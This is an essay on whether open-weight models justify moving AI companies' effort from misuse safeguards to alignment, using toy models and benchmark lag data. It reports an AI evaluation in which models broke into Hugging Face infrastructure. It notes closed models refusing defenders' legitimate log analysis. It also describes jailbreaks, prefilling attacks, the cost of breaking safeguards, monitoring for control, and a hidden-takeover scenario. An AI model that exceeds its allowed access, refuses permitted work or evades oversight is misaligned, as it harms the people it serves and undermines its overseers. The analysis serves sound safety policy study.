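# Open-weight models and the case for moving effort from misuse safeguards to alignment

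## Open-weight models, closed models and two kinds of safety work

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat application or a programming interface (API). Companies that run closed models do two kinds of safety work. They try to stop people from using the models to cause harm (misuse safeguards), and they try to make the models themselves behave as intended (alignment). One argument in AI safety is that good open-weight models remove most of the value of misuse safeguards, while alignment work keeps its value, so companies should move effort towards alignment.

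In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the security team wanted to use language models to analyze the attack log of more than 17,000 events. The team tried leading closed models first, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running it on its own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

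These users were defenders, and Hugging Face adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But attackers can get around those safeguards in the same way. A month earlier, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, who said hackers in Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

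### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the network's nodes connect to one another. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, also called parameters, until the outputs are good. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and train it further on data they choose, which is called fine-tuning. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have usually published only the weights and kept back the training code and data.

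A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers sits between the model and every user. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe much the same powers that come with this position. (Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, so this account of what release gives away comes partly from a company that releases weights.)

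- The developer can monitor use. Every request passes through its machines, so it can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware leaves no record with the developer.
- It can filter requests and answers with separate software. A developer can ship a filter alongside open weights too, but the user can just switch it off.
- It can ban an account, limit how much one user may ask, or admit only customers it has vetted. A public download admits everybody at once.
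- It can update the system. When someone finds a new trick for getting past the safeguards, a fix on the server reaches all users. People with downloaded copies install a fix only if they want it, and an attacker won't.
- It can withdraw the model altogether. Nobody can recall published weights.

In practice, the contrast between open and closed models is a bit less sharp. Hosting sites can take down a dangerous open-weight model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, though not for someone who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere. The largest open-weight models also need a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the added misuse risk from these models. But one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. Some developers of closed models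 also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its safeguards even though the developer keeps the weights.

### Misuse safeguards and alignment

Misuse safeguards are measures to stop people from getting harmful help from a model. They include training the model to refuse, watching for abuse, banning offenders, restricting access, and using classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, added classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they check the model's inputs and outputs in real time. They are meant to block long, connected help with building a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula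 of sarin. Anthropic accepts that they will sometimes block legitimate questions.

Alignment is work to make a model's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. One technique changes the text a model learns from early in training, which includes a lot of writing about AI, such as science fiction and news of AI systems going wrong. Researchers added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to this text, and the model's score on tests of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%, according to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy. Later training weakened the effect but did not erase it. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of early training still gave most of the benefit.

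Misuse starts with a person who wants something harmful and gets it from the model, whereas in misalignment the model does something harmful that nobody wanted from it. The Hugging Face case is also an example of misalignment. Five days after Hugging Face's statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in during one of its model evaluations. A filter on customers' requests could not have prevented this, because no customer had asked for anything.

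The gravest outcome that alignment work tries to prevent is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Some definitions are stricter than others. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their open-weight framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They say they will add the topic if the evidence changes.

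Some techniques serve both misuse prevention and alignment. Monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning can expose a malicious user or a misbehaving model, and in either case the operator can block the output or shut the system down. Refusal training also serves both, since it prevents misuse by shaping how the model behaves.

### Three routes to misuse

Someone who wants dangerous help from a capable model can try to get past the safeguards on the developer's own service. They can also steal a closed model's weights, or get them from someone who did, and run the model without safeguards. Or they can download weights that a developer has published.

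Different people are responsible for the defences on each route. Misuse safeguards protect the service. A company needs both standard and less common computer security measures to prevent theft. Anthropic describes more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up so much space that a slow enough connection gives the company time to notice a theft in progress. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. When weights are published, the developer that publishes them is responsible for the defence and has to do nearly all of it before release. Z.ai did some of this with GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its service, and published the weights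 only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

The argument for moving effort applies only to the safeguards on a closed developer's service. It does not extend to security against theft, because stolen weights create risks beyond misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose AI Lab Watch site scores AI companies on safety, makes this point in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). He calls misuse through the service a relatively small problem but counts theft among the large ones. If rivals can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, he argues, its developer cannot put safety first without risking being overtaken. Theft could also lead to open release, since a thief could publish the weights.

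### How safeguards came to carry the safety claim

A developer can defend releasing a model by showing either that the model cannot do anything very dangerous or that, although it might be able to, something prevents the harm. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies relied on the first argument. Then, within about three months, four of them changed their position on biology.

By Stein-Perlman's summary, four AI companies have said that their models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to create biological weapons. Anthropic said so first, about Claude Opus 4 in May, followed by OpenAI about ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Google DeepMind said so about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, and xAI about Grok 4, which it had released in July without saying so. In Stein-Perlman's account, the companies relied on safeguards on the service and on security that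 kept extremists from stealing the weights. He calls the safeguards "load-bearing" because the claim that the model is safe depends on them.

The companies presented much of this as precaution. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as "High capability", a level in its risk policy that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI then did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

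ChatGPT agent performed about as well as earlier OpenAI models such as o3 on the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an earlier AI Lab Watch post. The change therefore did not reflect a sudden jump in what models could do. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies had never properly shown that the previous generation lacked dangerous capabilities. So part of what changed was the companies' willingness to say that their models might have them. Still, the change raised the stakes of the work against misuse, because a way around the safeguards matters little unless the model has dangerous capabilities, and the developers now said that theirs might.

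### Who publishes the leading open-weight models

Each of these safety claims covers one company's own models. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 come mostly from other companies, most of them Chinese. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had come out a month before, led all open-weight models on the index used by Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Wang (2026), in *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems*, names DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and Z.ai alongside Moonshot, and by October Franzen counted a Xiaomi model among Kimi's competitors. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December.

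The division between the two groups isn't strict. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. But Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the developers of the leading US systems keep the weights of those systems private. Companies in Moonshot's position have a commercial reason to publish theirs. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and within three days it stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on hardware that Moonshot doesn't have.

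Anthropic and OpenAI control the safeguards on their own services, but not what Moonshot or Z.ai releases for download. When a closed model refuses a dangerous request but the user can turn to an open-weight model, how much harm does the refusal still prevent? Would the company prevent more harm by putting its next researcher, or its next million dollars, into alignment?

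## The argument as a claim about marginal value

Where a closed-model company should put its next researcher depends on marginal value, the harm that the next unit of effort averts. The effort so far may have averted a great deal, but that doesn't settle where the next unit should go. Written out in full, the argument for alignment runs as follows:

1. Open-weight models about as capable as the leading closed ones exist, or soon will.
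2. When a closed model refuses to help with something dangerous, the user can switch to one of them.
3. So safeguards on closed models avert little harm, since most of the people they stop get the same help elsewhere.
4. Switching does not reduce misalignment. If a company's own model acts against its developer's intentions, the damage comes from that model, whatever else people can download.
5. The staff, computing power and money that companies now spend on safeguards could go to alignment.
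6. So companies should move effort from safeguards to alignment.

"About as capable" has to mean about as capable at the harmful task. An open-weight model that trails badly in advanced mathematics may still write phishing emails well enough that a phisher loses nothing by using it instead of a frontier model. Another model could nearly match the frontier on average but lack the skill an attacker needs.

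Switching needn't take much skill. Casper (2025) reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face hosts about 7,000 models deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Users can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated", though the count doesn't show how capable the models are.

Attackers can also switch to another closed model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measured the cost of breaking four models' safeguards and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards, and $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every field tested. The testers found no such all-purpose attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000. Companies could end this kind of switching if they all raised their safeguards to the level of the best, but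 that would not affect models people have already downloaded.

The claim about misalignment covers only the closed company's own models. Open-weight models can be misaligned too, and Anthropic has said that they potentially carry a higher risk of both misuse and serious alignment problems than closed models do. A closed company's alignment work helps with open-weight models only if other developers adopt it.

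The argument is also limited to safeguard effort beyond what a company's safety claim requires. When the claim depends on safeguards, the company can't cut them below that level unless it withholds the model or changes the claim.

### Who has made the argument

The fullest statement of the argument is a comment on a job advertisement, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, in which the head of Anthropic's Safeguards team asked machine-learning engineers to work on the company's misuse classifiers. The first commenter replied that better protection against misuse through Anthropic's service would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe much less than work on misalignment would. One reason was that even complete protection would not prevent misuse of stolen or published weights, and the commenter put open-weight models about 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

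But the commenter had other reasons too. Misuse seemed a smaller risk than misalignment, and misuse through a service seemed much closer to being solved, or at least to being solvable with few resources. Most of the misuse risk from services also came from other companies' models, which Anthropic's safeguards don't protect, whereas its alignment research might improve safety at several companies. Most of this case would still hold if there were no open-weight models, so it supports the argument's conclusion without showing how much that conclusion depends on the premise about them.

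The head of the team agreed that alignment was extremely important, but replied that safeguards at one company can raise standards at others. While at Google DeepMind, the team's head had been influenced by what Anthropic did. Another commenter thought the main case for safeguards work was that it could help address misalignment. In this commenter's view, someone who chose projects with that in mind might contribute about as much as they would on Anthropic's alignment science team, but people without a particular advantage in safeguards should still prefer the alignment team by default.

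Two other forum exchanges look like the same argument at first sight. Both are about jailbreak robustness, a model's ability to resist prompts designed to get past its safeguards.

In 2023, Aidan O'Gara argued that research on robustness could help prevent catastrophic misuse. He assumed that closed models would have more dangerous capabilities than open ones, which he thought reasonable for the next few years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in comments and turned one of them into a post the following January, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024). In it, he calls most research on preventing misuse through an API "less leveraged", for most people, than work to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI.

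Greenblatt's reasons had little to do with open-weight models. He thought a company could catch serious misuse by monitoring, even if each model remained easy to trick. He expected large-scale cybercrime to take so many requests that society would probably notice before the damage became extreme. He also doubted that AI help made catastrophic bioterrorism much more likely, though he noted that people who knew more than he did were worried about it. He said his methods "don't help at all" with open models. He hoped developers would not publish the weights of models that make bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until strong defences existed, and he thought AI companies should manage catastrophic misuse. It would be a mistake to cite him for the view that open-weight models make safeguards on closed ones pointless.

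The 2025 exchange began when Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested, in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic stop letting API customers write the opening words of Claude's answer, a feature known as prefilling. A model that would normally refuse a dangerous request may comply if its answer seems to have already begun. OpenAI had disabled the feature even though customers loved it. Someone replying from Anthropic's side said one reason for keeping it was that the company thought its classifiers were robust to prefilling.

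Another commenter objected to the suggestion because the protection wasn't worth it. They thought companies generally shouldn't put jailbreak robustness ahead of other concerns, except as practice for future problems, and expected a direct trade-off between limiting smaller harms and reducing existential risk. They accepted, however, that companies would probably need robustness, or something like it, once models could help somewhat more with bioweapons. This argument is also about priorities and does not depend on what attackers can download.

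Some people accept the premises about open-weight models but resist the conclusion. A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, argues that closed companies' safeguards offer no protection against misuse of open models. Its author thinks the same of their defences against loss of control, since a closed company may control its own systems while many others run powerful open-weight models with few or no controls. On this view, open models weaken closed companies' work on both problems, and it isn't obvious which work they weaken more.

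### One capability, followed over time

A toy model with invented inputs helps show how much switching matters. In it, one dangerous capability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, stays equally dangerous for T months after the first closed model acquires it. Attackers with unrestricted access would do h units of harm a month. Safeguards block a share b of the harm attempted through closed models.

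For the first L months (the lag), no open-weight model has the capability, so the safeguards avert h × b a month. After that, only a share s of attackers stay with closed models, and the safeguards avert h × b × s a month. Over the whole period, the value of the safeguards is:

V = h × b × [L + s × (T − L)]

Let h be 100 units, b 0.8, T 36 months, L 5 months and s 0.1. The safeguards avert 400 units during the lag and 248 over the remaining 31 months, a total of 648. Without the open-weight model, they would have averted 80 units a month for all 36 months, or 2,880. The open-weight model therefore removes a bit more than three quarters of their value.

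This is the fixed-capability reading, and it supports the argument about as strongly as any reading could. The safeguards do most of their good in the first five months, and those months are a smaller fraction of the dangerous period the longer it lasts. Over a very long horizon, the safeguards keep little more than the share s of the value they would have had.

The result is quite sensitive to how attackers behave. If half of them stay with closed models, V rises to 1,640. Some might stay because they don't know about the alternatives, and others because they can't run the largest open-weight models. With s back at 0.1, lengthening the lag from 5 months to 12 raises V only to 1,152.

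The time horizon also matters. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner describes the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. She offers this as the realistic alternative to permanently stopping the spread of dangerous AI. She notes that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

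If defenders use the buffer to make the capability harmless by the time open models have it, then T equals L, the safeguards avert 400 units, and the open-weight model does not reduce that benefit. If defenders instead need 12 months, the safeguards avert 456 of a possible 960 units. So the fixed-capability reading supports the argument only where a capability stays dangerous well after open models acquire it. The buffer itself depends on the safeguards, because without them attackers could use the closed model from the first day.

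### All capabilities, at one moment

AI companies keep developing closed models with new dangerous capabilities. By the time open-weight models match last spring's closed models, safeguards are limiting misuse of newer capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have. A second toy model represents this reading, in which the frontier keeps moving.

Let the hazard be the harm per month that attackers could do with unrestricted use of the best model in existence, and suppose that it doubles every d months. Open-weight models trail by L months, so an attacker who has to rely on them can do only as much harm as the frontier allowed L months ago. That is 2^(−L/d) of the current hazard. Perfect safeguards on closed models would push every attacker back to this level and avert the rest. If they block only a share b of attempts, the share of the current hazard that they avert is:

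b × (1 − 2^(−L/d))

With b set to 1 and a lag of 5 months, safeguards avert about 44% of the hazard if it doubles every 6 months and about 13% if it doubles every 24. The formula gives the same share at every moment for as long as the lag and the doubling time hold. Other lags and doubling times give these shares:

| Lag of open-weight models | Hazard doubles every 6 months | Hazard doubles every 12 months | Hazard doubles every 24 months |
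|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 5 months | 44% | 25% | 13% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |

These figures assume that every attacker refused by a closed model immediately switches to an open one. If a tenth of them give up instead, the shares for a 5-month lag rise from 44% to 49% and from 13% to 22%.

This reading weakens the argument because safeguards keep providing protection as the company replaces its model. Safeguards on any single model lose most of their value within months, but each replacement brings new dangerous capabilities that attackers can't yet get elsewhere. When the hazard grows quickly, these new capabilities account for a large part of it. If the hazard doubles every 6 months, it grows 64-fold in three years, and so does the monthly harm that safeguards avert. The harm they fail to avert also grows 64-fold, so safeguards could become more valuable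 every year even as the world becomes more dangerous.

The two formulas are consistent. One describes a single capability over time, while the other adds up all the capabilities that exist at a given moment. At that moment, open-weight models already have every capability that frontier models had L months earlier, so safeguards protect only the capabilities gained since. The formulas don't determine how much of the danger comes from those recent gains.

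The danger from some kinds of misuse might level off. Once a model can give a would-be poisoner all the advice they can use, a better model adds little. As open-weight models reach that level, the share of harm that safeguards prevent falls towards zero. But if each generation of models makes possible attacks that the last one couldn't manage, safeguards can prevent a lot of harm even when open-weight models are only a few months behind. Overall benchmark scores aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because they don't measure how much more harm a slightly higher-scoring model makes possible.

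Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, takes the idea of a moving frontier to an extreme. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* reproduces a reply in which he guesses that a minor lab might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 frontier model in 2028. By then, he thinks, "an army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military, and would probably discover any terrorist group building a bioweapon with the older model. The toy model gives a similar result when growth is very fast. If the frontier's hazard doubled every two months, a model 12 months behind would carry less than 2% of it.

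Kokotajlo's point is about closed models as defenders, though, and the toy model has no defenders. The post's author objects that the bioweapons risk already exists in an early form, while the army of superintelligences does not. The author also doubts that any country could, within a couple of years, set up surveillance on the scale needed to catch such groups, or that people would want it to.

### Total and marginal value

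Even on the moving-frontier reading, open-weight models lower the return on extra safeguards work. If a company raised the share of misuse it blocks from 80% to 90%, it would avert another 10% of the hazard with no open rival, but about 4.4% with a 5-month lag and a 6-month doubling time. On the fixed-capability numbers, the same improvement is worth 81 units, down from 360.

Both formulas give every percentage point of blocking the same value. They leave out the work needed to gain each point, and the first points usually take less work than the last. A calculation in Greenblatt's post shows how quickly returns can fall. He imagines a company that can afford to have people review the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a biology service, and a plot that needs 100 requests. If the company has a 5% chance of catching each request, it has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one before the plotter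 finishes.

The same arithmetic shows that most of the value comes from the first few percentage points of detection. A 1% chance of catching each request gives a 63% chance of stopping the plot, and a 2% chance gives 87%. At 5%, only 0.6% of plots still get through, so doubling the rate to 10% can add very little. The monitoring system as a whole might therefore be extremely valuable while the next researcher to join the team adds almost nothing, and this would be true even if there were no open-weight models.

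The calculation depends on a few generous assumptions, such as treating each request as a separate chance of detection, though a trick that fools the monitor once may fool it every time. With 200 such plots, at least one would probably get through. Greenblatt's answer is that the company should shut the service or make the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to make bioweapons with the company's models. O'Gara, in *All of aog's Comments + Replies*, agreed that models of the time could probably monitor well enough, but warned that new kinds of attack might make defence harder.

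A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised a more basic problem. If a model became better than human experts at some part of weapons design, a handful of requests might be enough to do serious harm. With 5 requests instead of 100, a 5% detection rate stops only 23% of plots and a 10% rate stops 41%, so an engineer who could double the rate would make a large difference. Greenblatt conceded the point but thought AI might already have transformed the world by then. More capable models could therefore raise the marginal value of safeguards again, even though open-weight models reduce it.

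Alignment work also has diminishing returns, so the argument has to compare what one more researcher would add in each field. Suppose that, without open-weight models, the next safeguards researcher would avert three times as much harm as the next alignment researcher. On the fixed-capability numbers, open-weight models reduce the safeguards researcher's contribution to 22.5% of that level, or about two thirds of the alignment researcher's, so effort should move to alignment. On the moving-frontier numbers with a 6-month doubling time, the safeguards researcher still averts about 1.3 times as much harm as the alignment researcher, so effort should stay in safeguards. With a 24-month doubling time, the ratio falls to 0.4. The factor of three is invented, and a real decision would require an estimate of it, which can't be derived from the lag of open-weight models.

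Companies have begun to use a similar-sounding idea in their policies. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, Anthropic is meant to be candid about models that pose a risk in absolute terms but add little "marginal risk" because other developers' models are just as dangerous. This comparison measures how much danger one more model adds to what rivals have already released, not how much one more researcher would remove.

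This reasoning also causes trouble when every company follows it. Each can truthfully say that its own safeguards avert little harm, because attackers would go to a competitor, and each can cut them for that reason. If they all do, they remove safeguards that together prevented harm. The hope that good safeguards at one company raise standards at others partly answers this problem, and it means that an Anthropic safeguard may be worth more than the harm it averts on Anthropic's service. This answer is weaker for open-weight models, because their users can switch off even the best classifier.

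### Other uses for the effort

If the premises hold and one more researcher on safeguards would avert little harm, that researcher should work on something else, but not necessarily on alignment. People who worry about AI risk have proposed several other uses for the effort.

Security is one of them. In early 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in *All of Zach Stein-Perlman's Comments + Replies* that control and security were the most important things for a relatively responsible company. Control here means methods for using an AI system safely even if it turns out to be misaligned, for instance by having other models check its work. Greenblatt thinks the misuse monitoring he proposes carries over well to control. If so, some safeguards engineers could help address misaligned AI without changing jobs.

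Another option is to make open-weight models themselves safer. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts better safeguards for these models first among three responses. The other two are more resilient societies and clear standards for when a developer may publish weights. The technical ideas include models that resist tampering and "unlearning" methods that erase selected knowledge. A company that keeps its own weights closed can research these methods, but they will help only if the developers of open-weight models use them.

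The essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues for defences that don't involve the model, placed where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work on phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. The model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful, so it will refuse some innocent users and help some dangerous ones.

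For biological weapons, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* makes a similar case for controls on DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and restricted materials. Someone who needs these things has to get them whichever model gave the advice, so the effectiveness of the controls plausibly depends much less on whether models are open or closed.

The argument favours alignment because alignment keeps its value when attackers switch models, but the same is true of an email scanner or a check on DNA orders. The spread of open-weight models might therefore be a reason to move effort from one kind of misuse prevention to another, rather than to alignment. A company might still prefer alignment because it has unusual access to its own unreleased models and no special talent for screening DNA orders. That claim about comparative advantage is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence.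 Money is also easier to move than people, so a company could pay others to build the defences it can't build itself.

One way to fill the gap is to ask which problem will come with a warning. The 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether AI safety advocates should put political effort into getting open-weight models banned, and advises them to save it for the risk of AI takeover. The essay argues that governments tend to do little before a disaster and a great deal after one. Getting them to act early takes a great deal of political effort, so it is worthwhile only where the first disaster would come too late to learn from. Criminals using open-weight models will cause visible damage, and governments will respond. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, and the alignment research needed to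 prevent this could take years.

A company could use the same reasoning to favour alignment over defences against misuse, though the essay doesn't discuss how companies should divide their staff. The reasoning depends on how quickly the danger grows. The essay argues that AI will double the effectiveness of bioterrorism before it multiplies it by a thousand, and that the first small AI-assisted attack would make governments panic. It also acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before AI reaches the thousandfold increase.

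Going from a doubling to a thousandfold increase takes about nine more doublings. A warning might come at any time in those four and a half years if each doubling takes six months, or in a year and a half if each takes two. The faster pace would leave governments less time to react, but on the moving-frontier reading, safeguards on closed models would also avert a larger share of the harm at that pace.

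## Benchmark evidence on how far open models trail closed ones

The lag is the only input to the two toy models that researchers measure regularly. They find the first closed model that scored at least as high on a test as a given open-weight model, then measure the time between the two releases.

Raschka measured how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models on 3 December 2026, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains for comparing models over several years. Kimi scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By the day of the comparison, the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so it is smallest when measured on release day.

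*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum study by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measures the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. The thresholds are mostly five percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them 4.3 months later. Raschka's figure for R1 is the same interval, given as 130 days.

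The two methods don't always agree this well. The forum study counts every gap that a release closes, while Raschka counts only the time since a closed model first reached the new model's own score. A new open-weight model often crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models may have crossed the lowest of them long before, so the study should find longer lags even if both use the same data. For example, Kimi K2.5 closed one gap of about ten months even though it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

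Each toy model uses a different version of the lag. The fixed-capability reading uses the time that one capability stays exclusive to closed models, which the thresholds measure. The moving-frontier reading uses the age of the frontier that the best open-weight model matches on a given day, averaged over many days. Neither version gives the date when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model, which researchers can measure only after it happens.

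### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark doesn't stay useful for long, because early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and later models all score close to 100% on easy ones. Testers also rarely run every model on every benchmark. To compare models anyway, researchers use item response theory, a method from psychology for analysing exams.

When two students take different exams that share a few questions, a statistician can use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student. A student who got 60% on a hard exam may then rank above one who got 80% on an easy exam.

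The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the simplest version of the method, described in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model succeeds at the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI sets the scale so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, with a separate scale for cyber tasks.

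The separate scale matters because the method gives each model only one score. It assumes that a task hard for one model is hard for all of them. If a developer has trained a model heavily on hacking, its overall score will understate its hacking ability and overstate its other abilities.

### General capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. In October 2025 it used the index to estimate that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini.

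When Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. This figure depends on a fairly generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. Requiring the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's would have lengthened the lag to six months.

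The gap in index points fits the longer figure better. It averaged 8 points over those months, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had rated the model higher on coding, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

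The forum study found the same kind of discrepancy on a larger scale, using about 110 threshold crossings across nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The study attributes this difference to developers of open-weight models either failing to remove benchmark questions from their training data or training towards the tests. It speculates that the lag on real work is longer still, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks that private benchmarks contain.

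Part of the difference between the lags on private and public benchmarks may come from how people run the private ones. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other hosting companies, which sometimes introduce faults that lower the score. OpenAI also paid for one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Both would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. The public figures are also imperfect, because many of the scores come from the developers themselves.

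The spread between these estimates matters a lot for the argument. If the hazard doubles every 12 months and safeguards on closed models work perfectly, then by the moving-frontier formula those safeguards avert 16% of the hazard with a three-month lag and 44% with a ten-month lag.

### Cyber capability

General indexes mix hacking with school mathematics, so they are only a rough guide to what an attacker gains by switching. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking directly in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

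The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, taking apart a compiled program or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest were meant for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest, of which there were only eight, for people with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

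The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into and move through without help. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack chain, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

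AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on both kinds of test together. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they don't show how open or closed models would fare against a well-protected company.

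Soon afterwards, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a much stronger hacking model. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, with a score that matched the closed frontier's level 6 to 7 months earlier.

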